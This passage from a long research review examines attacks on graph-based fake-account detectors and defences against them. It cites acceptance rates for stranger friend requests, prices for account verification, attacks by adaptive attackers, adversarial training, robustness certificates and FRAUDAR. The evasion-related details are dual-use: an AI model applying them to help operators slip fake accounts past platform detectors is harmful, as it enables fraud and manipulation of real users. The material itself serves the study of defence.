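A less harmful side effect, which might help a defender, was a slight fall in the targets' local clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of an account's neighbours that are linked to each other. It fell because the targets' new neighbours often weren't linked to the old ones. The largest drop was on Facebook, from 0.540 to 0.492 for connected targets, and the smallest was on Epinions, from 0.473 to 0.472.

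Drops of this size would be hard to spot because, even before the attack, the average on Facebook ranged from 0.492 to 0.591 depending on how Wang and Gong picked the targets, a wider gap than any change the attack caused. A platform might spot them more easily by comparing each account with its own past than by comparing accounts with each other, but the study did not test either approach.

### How closely the tests resemble a real platform

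Copying real accounts makes the fakes structurally realistic in one respect but not in others. Half of the accounts in the copied graphs are fake, compared with under 1% in the Twitter graph. The fakes also have few links to real accounts. With 10,000 links between the halves, 95% to 99% of all links join two accounts of the same kind. An Epinions fake has on average about one-eighth of a link to a real user, while a Twitter fake has 127. The classifier was therefore solving an easy problem when it scored perfectly on these three graphs before the attack.

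The direction of this bias is unclear. Fakes that already have many real neighbours may need fewer changes to pass as real, but they also have more links in total, so each change has less effect.

The Facebook graph, from the Stanford SNAP collection of network data, combines several "ego-networks", each made up of one user, that user's friends and the links among them. There are ten, according to *SNAP Social Circles*, a University of Central Florida page on the data. Because the graph covers only ten people's social circles, its density is no guide to the density of Facebook as a whole.

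The Twitter graph contains actual fake accounts, but its labels come from Twitter's own suspensions, which missed some fakes. Some of the accounts labeled real in the experiments were therefore fake. *SybilFuse* reports a manual check of the 100 accounts that its detector ranked as most suspicious. Twitter had suspended 71 of them. Of the 29 that were still active, 24 were fake, 3 were real and 2 were unclear because their profiles were protected. The share of fakes among ordinary active accounts must be far lower, since this check covered only the most suspicious accounts.

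*SybilFuse* also found that half of the suspended accounts had no link to another suspended account, and that nearly all the rest belonged to one large connected group. A connected set of 100 targets could only have come from that group, so the Twitter results for connected targets don't represent the half of the fakes that had only real or unlabelled neighbours.

The classifier's accuracy on Twitter before the attack is harder to explain. Wang and Gong report that it missed none of the targets, but *SybilFuse* gives an AUC (the chance that a random fake outranks a random real account) of only 0.74 for a closely related classifier on the same graph with the same number of labels. If a classifier catches every fake, every real account it passes must rank below every fake, so the share of real accounts it passes can't exceed the AUC. A classifier with an AUC of 0.74 would therefore have to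 flag at least 26% of real accounts to catch every fake. Either Wang and Gong's classifier was much more accurate than the related one, or their targets were unusually easy to catch, or the classifier was already flagging a large share of real users. They give no false positive rate for Twitter that would settle the question.

A false negative in these experiments is a fake account whose score fell below zero. Platforms that send the most suspicious accounts to human reviewers rank accounts by score instead, and a fake account just below zero could still rank above most real users. The reported rates don't show whether reviewers would have reached that account.

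Finally, the experiments used stored copies of the graphs, and the defender never responded. The attacker made all the changes, and the classifier then ran again with the same labels. On a live platform, moderators could add new labels, look at when the links appeared, or check devices and payment details. The classifier that Wang and Gong attacked judged every unlabelled account by its links alone. An attacker would also have trouble telling whether the changes had worked on a live platform, since an account that is still active may have fooled the classifier or may be waiting for review.

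## What changing edges costs an operation

Wang and Gong chose the costs in their simulated attack for illustration. A real operator must be able to afford the changes, and the accounts must remain useful to the campaign afterwards. The best evidence on both comes from researchers who ran fake accounts on real platforms and recorded how many users accepted their connection requests, and from the prices sellers charge for fake accounts.

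### How often real users accept a stranger

In *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 fake accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. They expected Facebook to be difficult because people there mostly connect with friends and family. The accounts first sent friend requests to 5,053 users picked at random, and later to 3,517 friends of the users who had accepted. The accounts ended up with 3,055 friends, or about 30 each.

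Other researchers have run similar tests elsewhere, often for unrelated reasons. In *LinkedOut?*, Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill (2024) studied racial discrimination by sending connection requests from more than 400 invented profiles to about 20,000 LinkedIn users. *The Security of Organizations and Individuals in Online Social Networks* (2016) describes using a fake profile on Xing, a German business network, to approach well-connected strangers and then the staff of one chosen organisation.

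On Twitter (now X), anyone can follow anyone, so the useful measure is how many people follow back. In *Understanding and Combating Link Farming in the Twitter Social Network*, Ghosh, Viswanath and colleagues (2012) used a blank account to follow 500 users drawn from the 100,000 who followed the most known spammers. In *#TeamFollowBack*, Elmas, Randl and Attia (2024) also used blank accounts, but started with randomly chosen active users. The bots in *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading* (2020) had been running for a month before they approached anyone.

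| Study | Platform | Users approached | Accepted or followed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boshmaf and colleagues | Facebook | Random users | 19.3% |
| Boshmaf and colleagues | Facebook | Friends of users who had accepted | 54.6% |
| Evsyukova and colleagues | LinkedIn | US users | 23% (Black profiles), 26% (White profiles) |
| *The Security of Organizations and Individuals in Online Social Networks* | Xing | Random users with over 400 contacts | 65.6% |
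| *The Security of Organizations and Individuals in Online Social Networks* | Xing | Staff of one organisation | 25.9% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Twitter | Users who often followed spammers | 13% |
| *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading* | Twitter | Potential subjects of a political experiment | 19.3% |
| Elmas and colleagues | X | Random active users | 3.3% |
| Elmas and colleagues | X | Followers of accounts that had followed back | 39.2% |

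Thirty friends per account is more than the 20 changes that Wang and Gong allowed by default, so an operator can probably get enough links, but getting the right ones is harder. On Xing, 59 of 90 well-connected strangers accepted the fake profile's requests, but only 22 of 85 people in the chosen organisation did before Xing blocked the profile. Wang and Gong's attack relied on carefully chosen changes, whereas an operator can choose whom to ask but not who accepts. They did not test an attacker limited in this way, who might do much worse than their figures suggest.

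The easiest links to get tend to be the least informative. Ghosh and colleagues examined 41,352 spam accounts that Twitter had suspended. These accounts had followed over 15 million users, and about one in thirteen of those users followed at least one of them back. 100,000 users supplied 60% of the spammers' incoming links. Many were bloggers, marketers and businesses who followed back nearly everyone to build their own audience. Users with few followers, who make up most of Twitter, rarely followed back.

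Elmas and colleagues then followed 2,628 of the accounts that had followed them back, this time from accounts named "DO NOT FOLLOW BACK" with a stop sign as the profile picture. Forty-four per cent followed back anyway, which suggests that their follow-backs were automated.

Such a link may still help against a classifier that weights all links equally, but Facebook's SybilEdge would give the acceptance no weight. The users a fake account sends requests to can also reveal that it is fake. Breuer and colleagues found that 65% of Facebook users were at least 1.5 times as likely to receive a request from one kind of account, real or fake, as from the other.

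It is much harder to get people to follow an account voluntarily. In *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), researchers paid for advertisements on X asking people to follow Those Nerdy Girls, a genuine health account. Two campaigns produced three new followers in total, with success rates of 0.03% and 0.01%.

Platforms can also slow an operator down. In response to the 2011 experiment, Facebook told The Register (2011) that it used classifiers for friend requests and fake accounts, and limited how quickly each account could act.

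### What an operator loses by removing links

Removing a link can also remove the benefit the operator wanted from it. At the time of Ghosh and colleagues' study, search engines ranked tweets partly by how well connected the accounts that posted them were. The spam accounts had a median of 35 followers, compared with 7 for random users. The top 100,000 of Twitter's roughly 55 million accounts by PageRank included 304 of the spam accounts. PageRank is a score that depends on how many followers an account has and how well connected those followers are. An operator whose accounts follow one another to rank higher in search would lose some of that ranking by cutting the links.

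The links may even be the product. Elmas and colleagues found twelve communities of accounts, and in eleven of them at least 97% of the follows were mutual. In the twelfth, from Thailand, a central group followed many outer accounts that did not follow anyone back. The researchers suspect the central accounts served as fake followers. A seller of followers cannot remove the follows without withdrawing what the customer bought. Similarly, in Meta's "Mother-Child" network, the comments that linked the cruder accounts to the main ones also brought the main accounts an audience.

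Removing links mainly hurts campaigns that amplify themselves. An operator that uses each account separately to advertise or approach victims doesn't need its accounts to be connected. On Renren, four-fifths of the fake accounts had no link to another fake, and on Twitter, 82% of the spammers' followers were users the spammers had followed first. Most of the changes in Wang and Gong's attack added links rather than removing them.

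A platform can also penalise real users who link to fake accounts. Ghosh and colleagues propose a score called Collusionrank, which lowers an account's ranking if it follows known spammers or follows others who do. Starting with 600 known spammers, it pushed 94% of all 41,352 spammers into the bottom tenth of the ranking. It also demoted real users who followed many spammers, which would give them a reason to be more selective about whom they follow. The test used a stored copy of the network, so it couldn't show whether users would change their behaviour.

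### Links that an operator cannot simply delete

When two accounts unfriend each other, the platform can still keep records of their friendship and any requests they sent. It can also keep records of devices and payment details they shared, so separating the accounts later doesn't erase the earlier connection.

Phone numbers are another example, since most platforms ask for one at registration. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, cheap virtual numbers often carry data that identifies their supplier, and many platforms now block them. A platform can also ban the internet address used in a failed registration.

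Shared activity also links accounts. Accounts that reviewed the same ten products stay connected as long as the reviews are up. Deleting the reviews would break the visible connection, but it would also remove the ratings the seller paid for.

### What it costs to replace an account

Account losses were moderate in the early experiments. Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts that Boshmaf and colleagues ran, all because users had reported them as spam. *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2014) reports that Twitter detected 31% of 120 automated accounts within a month.

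Facebook has since disabled far more accounts at registration. In the first quarter of 2019 it disabled 2.2 billion accounts, most of them during or within minutes of their creation. Breuer and colleagues write that fake accounts that got past this stage and made connections were still about 5% of monthly active users that year.

Buying fake engagement is still cheap. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, bought fake likes, comments and other interactions on seven platforms in late 2025. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* reports that more than 30,000 accounts delivered over 100,000 interactions for about 252 euros, or a quarter of a cent each. Four weeks later, most of the accounts were still active on most of the platforms. The Russian network VKontakte was an exception and removed 96%.

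The Cambridge researchers track what vendors charge to verify a new account by text message, for over 500 platforms. These are average prices for the year to July 2025:

| Country of registration | Price per verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

At the US price, verifying replacements for the 100 target accounts in Wang and Gong's default attack would cost $26. But when the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a buyer had to pay for failed attempts, the first vendor's price per verified account would be nearly five times the advertised price.

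These prices are for newly registered, verified accounts, which have no friends or history. Boshmaf and colleagues' accounts took up to eight weeks to gain 30 friends each, although the researchers paused them several times. A campaign that depends on established accounts therefore loses much more than 26 cents when a platform removes one. The loss is mostly time, which the prices don't include.

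### Evidence in the result a campaign wants

A campaign to raise a product's rating succeeds only if the rating changes. That change can be evidence of manipulation whatever the accounts' links look like. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, use it as their starting point, and look at who took part only afterwards. Their method works as follows:

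1. Take a block of a product's ratings and compare it with the product's reference, meaning its usual mix of one- to five-star ratings. The measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest total movement, in stars per rating, that would turn one mix into the other.
2. Subtract the average distance that chance alone would produce in a block of that size. The result is the block's evidence.
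3. Fix that number before looking at any account's identity.
4. Give each account a score by adding up the evidence from every block in which it took part, counting a block once for each rating that the account gave.

In symbols, the evidence d from one block and the score S of one account are

d = W₁(observed ratings, reference) − average W₁ expected by chance

S = sum over all blocks of (the account's ratings in the block × d)

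Suppose a product usually gets equal numbers of four-star and five-star ratings, but a block of 30 reviews has 6 fours and 24 fives. Moving 30% of the ratings by one star would restore the usual mix, so the distance is 0.3. Chance alone gives 30 honest reviews an average distance of about 0.07, and subtracting this leaves about 0.23 as the block's evidence. An account that gave one rating in each of eight such blocks would score about 1.84.

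Without the subtraction, every active account's score would grow over time, because a distance can't be negative. In a simulation with no manipulation, the average distance was 0.045 per block before the subtraction and almost exactly zero after it. Blocks closer to the reference than expected have negative values, so an honest reviewer's positive and negative values should roughly cancel.

Fixing the evidence first prevents the circular argument of picking suspicious accounts and then treating their ratings as proof that someone manipulated the product. It also means that adding or removing friendships doesn't change the score. An honest customer who reviewed a manipulated product receives the same added evidence as the paid reviewers, so Guo and colleagues intend the score for choosing which accounts to investigate, not for removing them automatically.

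### Tests on Amazon reviews

Nobody knows exactly which historical Amazon reviews are fake, so Guo and colleagues created their own. They used real reviews of home and kitchen products and treated each product's first 120 ratings as its reference. In a later block of 30 ratings, they changed six lower ones to five stars and assigned them to invented accounts. They repeated the experiment 30 times with different samples of 2,000 products.

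They report the ROC-AUC, a fuller name for the AUC used earlier, which here is the chance that a planted account outscores a comparison account. The first comparison was with real reviewers of the same products:

| Ratings per planted account | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 0.626 |
| 8 | 0.706 |
| 16 | 0.797 |

Every row used the same planted ratings, split among a different number of accounts. Counting each account's ratings worked far better than the method, with a ROC-AUC of 0.998 for accounts with two ratings and 1.000 for those with four or more. Most of the real reviewers had presumably reviewed only one of the affected products, so this comparison doesn't show that the method adds anything to a count.

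The researchers therefore gave each planted account a "clean twin" that reviewed the same eight products at the same times, but with the original ratings. Counting ratings can't tell a planted account from its twin, so its ROC-AUC is 0.500. The evidence score reached 0.744, and 0.794 in a second test on electronics. These scores used the difference between the manipulated and original versions of each block, but a real platform has only one version. Scores calculated from one version at a time were similar, at 0.748 and 0.755.

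Finding the planted accounts among about 1.68 million real reviewers was harder. An investigator would have to check 5,144 accounts in order of evidence score to find half of the planted accounts, but only 907 in order of number of ratings. The score was more useful among equally active accounts. The typical planted account ranked above about 93% of real reviewers who also had exactly eight ratings.

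Ratings also drift without manipulation. In later blocks that the researchers had not altered, the average evidence was 0.104, even after they allowed for uncertainty in the reference. The planted ratings added only 0.076 on average. A platform using this method would have to keep its references up to date, or it would often mistake ordinary change for manipulation.

Small manipulations can make a block look more normal. In a test on products with plenty of lower ratings to replace, the ROC-AUC against clean twins was 0.838 when the researchers changed nine ratings per block, 0.514 when they changed six and 0.182 when they changed three. With three changes, the average block moved closer to its reference, so the planted accounts scored lower than their twins. A seller who bought reviews to restore a falling rating could therefore benefit without producing any positive evidence. A campaign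 has to give something up to hide only when it needs to push the rating away from its usual level.

The method complements evidence from links. Guo and colleagues compared it with a team score, based on how often the same accounts reviewed the same products. When the planted accounts did not work in fixed teams, the team score was no better than chance, while the rating evidence reached 0.748. When accounts worked in teams but left honest ratings, the team score reached 1.000 and the rating evidence 0.500. On a mixture of the two, adding the scores gave 0.874, compared with 0.750 for the better one alone. Breaking up teams to avoid a similarity network would not hide the change in ratings.

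Guo and colleagues exclude one-off attacks, disposable accounts and accounts that the platform can't link from one use to the next. The test with one rating per account shows why, since detection was no better than chance. A platform might still notice that a product's ratings had shifted and discount them without knowing who was responsible. The researchers also didn't test a campaign that adapts to the detector.

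Many campaigns don't aim to change a number that a platform monitors. Boshmaf and colleagues' accounts, for example, collected personal data. Befriending users raised the share whose email addresses the accounts could see from 2.4% to 71.8%. This didn't require changing any rating or ranking, and neither does a scam that needs only a few victims.

### Whether AI makes accounts disposable

If AI makes convincing fake accounts cheap enough, operators could use each one once and discard it. AI has already made some parts of a persona cheaper. The LinkedIn profiles had AI-generated photographs, which participants in a separate test couldn't identify as fake. The profiles' acceptance rates of 23% to 26% are only slightly above the 19.3% rate at which Facebook users accepted requests from random strangers in 2011, but the platforms are too different for this to show a trend.

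AI probably saves the most money on writing. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought either 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments. A comment cost 450 times as much as a view, presumably in part because someone had to write it. A language model can now write comments for very little money, as in the Israeli network that Meta removed. Summarizing its 2025 experiment in Small Wars Journal, StratCom wrote that AI-enabled bots blend into real conversations where they would once have been obvious spam.

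AI does not make phone numbers cheaper. Verification costs roughly sixty times as much in Japan as in Russia. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification, and the gap has little to do with writing or photographs. In the Amazon trade, the seller also has to refund the price of the product for each review, however cheap the account is.

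An account discarded after one use has little time to gain friends or a history, and it resembles the new accounts that SybilEdge was built to catch. Keeping the account longer gives it time to gain both, but using it repeatedly also creates the record that Guo and colleagues' method needs. AI could weaken this trade-off by letting an operator maintain thousands of accounts for months and use each only once or twice. Commercial sellers may already use each account only a few times. StratCom's purchases averaged only about three interactions per account, although the same accounts may have served other customers. The available prices cover registrations and individual interactions, so they don't show what it costs to maintain a convincing account for months.

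## Classifiers built to withstand changed edges

The classifiers that Wang and Gong attacked had no protection against changed edges. Researchers have published dozens of methods meant to provide it. Some clean the graph first by deleting edges that look out of place. Others change how the classifier uses an account's neighbours, or include attacked graphs in its training. The most ambitious come with a robustness certificate, a proof that no set of edge changes up to a stated number can change the classifier's answer for an account.

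Most of the tests use citation graphs, where the nodes are scientific papers and the links are citations. The classifier predicts each paper's topic from its words and links. These graphs are popular because they are small, public and fully labelled. Three common ones are Citeseer (2,110 papers), Cora-ML (2,810) and PubMed (19,717), and a typical paper has only about four to six links. Nobody has a reason to hide a paper's topic, so the results apply only indirectly to fake accounts.

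### Attackers who know the defence

Jaccard-GCN, one of the simplest defences, deletes links between papers that have too few words in common, because earlier attacks tended to link dissimilar papers. GNNGuard also filters links by similarity, but inside the neural network. SVD-GCN replaces the graph with a simplified version that keeps only its broad patterns. Soft-Median keeps the links but replaces the average over a paper's neighbours with something closer to a median, which a few unusual neighbours can't shift far.

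Researchers who proposed such defences usually tested them with attacks designed for an ordinary graph neural network. An attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it, for example by using only links that the defence's filter lets through. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defences by type and chose seven popular ones before running any experiments. They then designed attacks on each of the seven, with full knowledge of how it worked.

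On Cora-ML and Citeseer, the defences' robustness (their accuracy over a range of limits on how many links the attacker could change) was on average 40% lower than under standard attacks. Almost half of the seven defences did worse than an undefended network, and most of the others did about the same. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when the attack changed 2% of the links. The researchers took about half an hour to break Jaccard-GCN and about three days to break SVD-GCN. Soft-Median and GRAND kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported.

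These attackers knew the model, its parameters and all the data, which few operators of fake accounts would know. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments in which the attacker usually didn't know which defence was in use. When six established attacks changed one link per target paper in the Cora graph, an undefended network misclassified 26% to 32% of the targets, compared with 7% to 8% for GNNGuard. GNNGuard was also one of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested, so much of its protection seems to depend on the attacker not knowing about it.

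Both studies found that nodes with many links are harder to attack, as Wang and Gong had found on Facebook. Ngo and colleagues add that the usual way of choosing targets includes too few of these nodes, which makes attacks look more effective than they are.

### Training on attacked graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the classifier throughout its training. In each round, an attack looks for the edge changes that do most harm to the current version, and the training then adjusts the classifier to give the right answers on the altered graph. In symbols, the training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

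minimum over θ of [ maximum over G′ in B(G) of loss(θ, G′) ]

- G is the original graph.
- B(G) is the set of graphs that an attacker could produce from G within the edge budget.
- The loss measures how wrong the classifier's answers are.

*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier tests of adversarial training were flawed. The classifier had seen the test papers and their original links during training, so it could score perfectly by remembering the original graph and ignoring the attacker's changes. Most of the reported gains came from this leak. The tests also limited only the total number of changes, which let the attacker replace all of a paper's links several times over.

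Gosch and colleagues kept the test papers out of the training graph. In their main attack, they also capped the changes to each paper at half its number of links, rounded down. They combined adversarial training with GPRGNN, a network that learns how much weight to give to near and distant neighbours. On Citeseer, with a total budget of about a quarter of the test papers' links, the results were:

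| Classifier | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 72.0% | 45.3% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 71.8% | 56.2% |
| GPRGNN | 74.2% | 50.8% |
| Soft-Median | 72.9% | 61.5% |
| GPRGNN with adversarial training | 73.7% | 70.1% |

These attacks did take the defence into account, so the improvement is much better evidence than the earlier claims. But the cap matters, because it would let an average Enron account change only five of its 11 links, whereas Wang and Gong's attacker could change 20. Without the cap, the best accuracy in the same test was 64.3%.

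A classifier can also become robust by learning to ignore the links. Gosch and colleagues saw this on a small example graph when they trained GPRGNN without the cap. The resulting network was hard to fool by changing links, but it used little of the information in them. On a citation graph, it could still use the words of each paper, which the attacker in these tests could not change. A detector of fake accounts would have to rely on profiles and posts, which the operator of those accounts writes.

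*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger attack, which lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best previous one. It also did more damage to classifiers with adversarial training. For many networks, including some designed to be robust, changing about 5% of the links made them less accurate than a model that ignores links. Soft-Median stayed more accurate than that model until the attacker could change at least 20% of the links. Training against the new attack made classifiers only slightly more robust, so the 2023 accuracy figures are probably too optimistic.

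Goel, Moriano and colleagues (2025), in *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks*, tested six graph neural networks that sort nodes into communities, using synthetic and citation graphs. Attacks did less damage when the communities were well separated. That would help against fake accounts that cluster together, but most of the fake accounts on Renren did not.

### Proving that an answer cannot change

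A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every possible attack within its budget. The usual way to get one is randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. The defender makes many copies of the graph, alters each copy at random, and classifies the account in every copy. The most common result becomes the final classification.

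Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, give a general method for calculating how many changed edges such a vote can withstand. Suppose the defender flips each possible link with probability 0.1, so an existing link disappears from a tenth of the copies and a missing link appears in a tenth of them. The attacker then adds one link to the original graph. This affects how often that link appears in the copies, but every other link appears as often as before:

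| Type of copy | Share of copies made from the original graph | Share of copies made from the attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
| Without the added link | 90% | 10% |
| With the added link | 10% | 90% |

The defender knows what share of all copies voted "fake" before the attack. To prove anything, the defender has to assume that these votes came as far as possible from copies without the link, since the attack makes those rarer. If 94.4% of the copies voted "fake", then at worst 90 percentage points came from copies without the link and 4.4 from copies with it. The attack makes the copies without the link nine times rarer and the copies with it nine times more common, so the share of "fake" votes becomes

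90% ÷ 9 + 4.4% × 9 ≈ 50%

If "fake" receives more than about 94.4% of the votes, it keeps its majority whichever link the attacker changes. The same calculation works for removing a link.

With two changes, 81% of the copies made from the original graph contain neither change, 18% contain one and 1% contain both. Among copies made from the attacked graph, those shares are 1%, 18% and 81%. In the worst case, the "fake" votes on the original graph fill the first two groups, which provide only 19% of the vote after the attack. The other 31% needed to reach half the vote must come from copies with both changes. The attack makes these copies 81 times more common, so about 0.38% of the original copies are enough to supply that 31%. The "fake" share of the original vote must therefore be 81% + 18% + 0.38%, or about 99.4%.

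For up to six changes, the required share follows a simple formula, where r is the number of changes:

required vote share = 1 − ½ × (1/9)^r

| Changed links | Vote share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% |
| 2 | 99.4% |
| 3 | 99.93% |
| 4 | 99.992% |
| 5 | 99.9992% |

The defender can't classify every possible copy, so they estimate the vote share from a sample. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies per certificate and a confidence level of 99%. If all million gave the same label, the defender could conclude that the true share was at least about 99.9995%, which is enough to certify five changes but not six.

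Wang and Gong's attacker could make 20 changes per account and 2,000 in total. The certificate counts changes anywhere in the graph, so it would have to cover all 2,000 to rule out that attack.

Smoothing may certify a wrong answer, such as a fake account classified as real. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose answers are both correct and certified.

### Noise that suits a sparse graph

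In most social networks, nearly all possible links are missing, so flipping a tenth of the possible links would leave more false links than real ones. In the Facebook graph that Wang and Gong used, the average account has links to 44 of the 4,038 others. In each copy it would lose about 4 of those links and gain about 400 false ones, so more than nine-tenths of its links would be false. Lowering the flip probability to 0.01 would still add about 40 false links per account, and a label would then need 99.5% of the vote to be guaranteed against a single changed link.

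Bojchevski and colleagues therefore delete existing links with one probability and add missing links with a much smaller one, a method they call sparsity-aware smoothing. In one of their tests, these probabilities were 0.4 and 0.00002. At those rates, the Facebook account would lose about 18 of its 44 links in each copy and gain a false one in about 8% of the copies.

The copies now resemble the original graph, but added links are much harder to certify against than removed ones. With these probabilities, certifying against one removed link requires about 80% of the vote, while one added link requires about 99.998%. An added link almost never appears by chance in copies of the original graph, so the vote gives the defender very little information about how the classifier would respond to one. Bojchevski and colleagues also found added links the hardest to certify against in their experiments,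 and concluded that none of the three graph neural networks they tested was really robust.

Attackers mostly add links, but Bojchevski and colleagues point out that a certificate against removals is still useful when a platform sees the graph only after the attack, because removing the added links would restore the original graph. If the classifier judges an account real and the vote certifies that answer against five removals, then five added links can't be the reason for it. At the probabilities above, such a certificate requires about 99.5% of the vote.

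Training also makes a large difference. Gosch and colleagues calculated certificates on Citeseer, with links deleted at a probability of 0.6 and added at a probability of 0.01. An ordinary graph convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 1.7% against three added links and 4.8% against five removed ones. GPRGNN with adversarial training reached about 71% in both cases.

### Certificates for twenty or more changes

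More noise can certify more changes, but it usually makes the classifier too inaccurate to be useful. In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to recover the lost accuracy. Before classifying each noisy copy of the graph, their method removes links between nodes with dissimilar features and adds links between similar ones. It then discards low-confidence votes, and Lai and colleagues prove that the result can still be certified.

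They compared sparsity-aware smoothing with and without these steps. The table gives certified accuracy against 20 added links and, in a separate test with different noise, against 20 removed links:

| Graph | 20 added, smoothing alone | 20 added, with AuditVotes | 20 removed, smoothing alone | 20 removed, with AuditVotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 14.7% | 72.6% | 51.7% | 65.9% |
| Cora-ML | 14.0% | 71.3% | 48.8% | 66.7% |
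| PubMed | Out of memory | 80.0% | 58.7% | 66.9% |

This is a large advance on certificates for three or five changes, but the links may contribute little to it. To certify added links, Lai and colleagues added each missing link with probability 0.2 and deleted each existing one with probability 0.6. A typical Citeseer paper would keep about 1.4 of its 3.6 links and gain about 420 false ones. The repair step then has to choose among all these links by comparing the papers' words. Certified accuracy on Citeseer was also the same for 20 added links as for fewer, which is what we would expect if the classifications depended mainly on the text.

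This certificate covers only changes to links, but an operator on a social network could also rewrite the accounts' profiles to resemble those of real users. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the repair step helps less when the features are missing or uninformative.

Other certificates need no random noise. GNNCert and a later version, AGNNCert, sort the links into fixed groups by the identities of the two nodes they join. A classifier votes on each group separately. One changed link affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If all 20 votes agree, an attacker who changes nine links can flip at most nine votes, which leaves a majority of at least 11 for the original answer.

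With 20 groups on Cora-ML, the repair step raised GNNCert's certified accuracy against seven changes from 65.1% to 74.2%. Lai and colleagues also tested AGNNCert with 100 groups on a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products. Certified accuracy against 30 changes was 83.0% without the repair step and 83.6% with it. Each group contains only about half a link per product, so here too most of the information probably comes from the products' features.

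Twenty or thirty changes anywhere in a graph of millions of nodes is still a small budget. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) likewise describes certificates in general as limited to modest budgets and restricted kinds of attack. An attacker can also attack the certificate itself. Akhondzadeh and colleagues changed 5% of the links around the target nodes in Cora-ML, and certified accuracy against three removals fell below the accuracy of a model that ignores links. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so a defender who checked only that would not have noticed the attack.

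### A limit on hiding among honest items

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, prove a different kind of guarantee, designed for fraud detection. Their method looks for groups of accounts that have reviewed the same products or followed the same users. Fraudsters can try to blend in by also reviewing honest products, which the paper calls camouflage. The guarantee limits how many links a group of fake accounts can give its customers before the group stands out, but it doesn't certify each account's label.

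The method gives every group of accounts and items a score:

score = total weight of the links inside the group ÷ number of accounts and items in the group

A link to an item with d links has weight 1 / log(d + 5), using the natural logarithm. Links to popular items therefore count for less, since many honest users share them. The algorithm starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the account or item that contributes least to the score. It then returns the highest-scoring group it found, which always scores at least half as much as the best group in the graph.

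Suppose 100 fake accounts each review the same 20 products, which nobody else has reviewed. The group has 2,000 links, each with a weight of about 0.215, and 120 members, so its score is about 3.6. If the accounts then review thousands of honest products as camouflage, the score stays the same, because those links lead outside the group and don't alter the weights inside it.

The guarantee also limits how many reviews the operator can sell. If the highest-scoring group the algorithm found had a score of 1, no group in the graph could score more than 2. The 100 accounts could then have given each of the 20 products at most 47 reviews instead of 100, however much camouflage they used. The operator would need more accounts to give each product more reviews.

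The limit is looser for customers who are already popular. If each of the 20 products also had 10,000 honest reviews, the fake group would score only about 1.8 with all its 2,000 links in place, and could go unnoticed. The method also works only if the accounts share customers, so it wouldn't catch fakes that each approach different victims.

Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR on a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follows. It found a dense group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers.

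### Tests on fraud and bot data

Apart from FRAUDAR, the defences described so far have little support from data on fraud or fake accounts. Predicting topic labels is also easier in one respect, because no topic is as rare as fake accounts are on most platforms. If 1% of accounts are fake, a detector that labels every account genuine is 99% accurate, so accuracy on citation graphs does not directly estimate how many fakes a defended classifier would miss.

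Adversarial training has the most support outside citation graphs. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, applied it to neural networks built to detect money laundering. In their graphs, accounts are nodes and each payment between two accounts is a separate link. Redirecting a limited number of payments to different recipients made the detectors considerably worse at finding suspicious payments or patterns, and adversarial training consistently reduced the damage.

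Heijmans and colleagues used synthetic graphs and what they describe as realistic laundering data. Their attacker knows everything about the detector and can redirect any payment, including those between people uninvolved in the crime. A real launderer controls far fewer payments, so the test probably overstates the danger. The researchers also penalised attacks that changed how often money returned to its starting point after two or three payments, since a bank could notice this without using the classifier.

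*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports similar gains for detectors of malicious computer traffic. Training on slightly altered harmless traffic made the detectors more robust, even against much larger changes than those in the training data. Adding nodes to the traffic graph had an effect only when the attacker added more than 100.

*RoBCtrl* (2025) reports that structural attacks reduced the performance of social bot detectors based on graph neural networks. It does not test a defense, and acknowledges that it leaves adversarial training and more robust designs unaddressed. A test of defenses on bot data would need to let the attacker change profiles and posts as well as links, because several of the best results on citation graphs rely on features that the attacker was not allowed to change.

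## When coordinated activity can be told apart from chance

The attacks and defences described so far mostly concern links that accounts declare, such as friendships and follows. The edges of a similarity network come from behaviour instead, so an operator can change them only by changing what the accounts do or when they do it.

Since people also act alike for innocent reasons, the analyst needs to know how much similarity to expect when nobody is coordinating.

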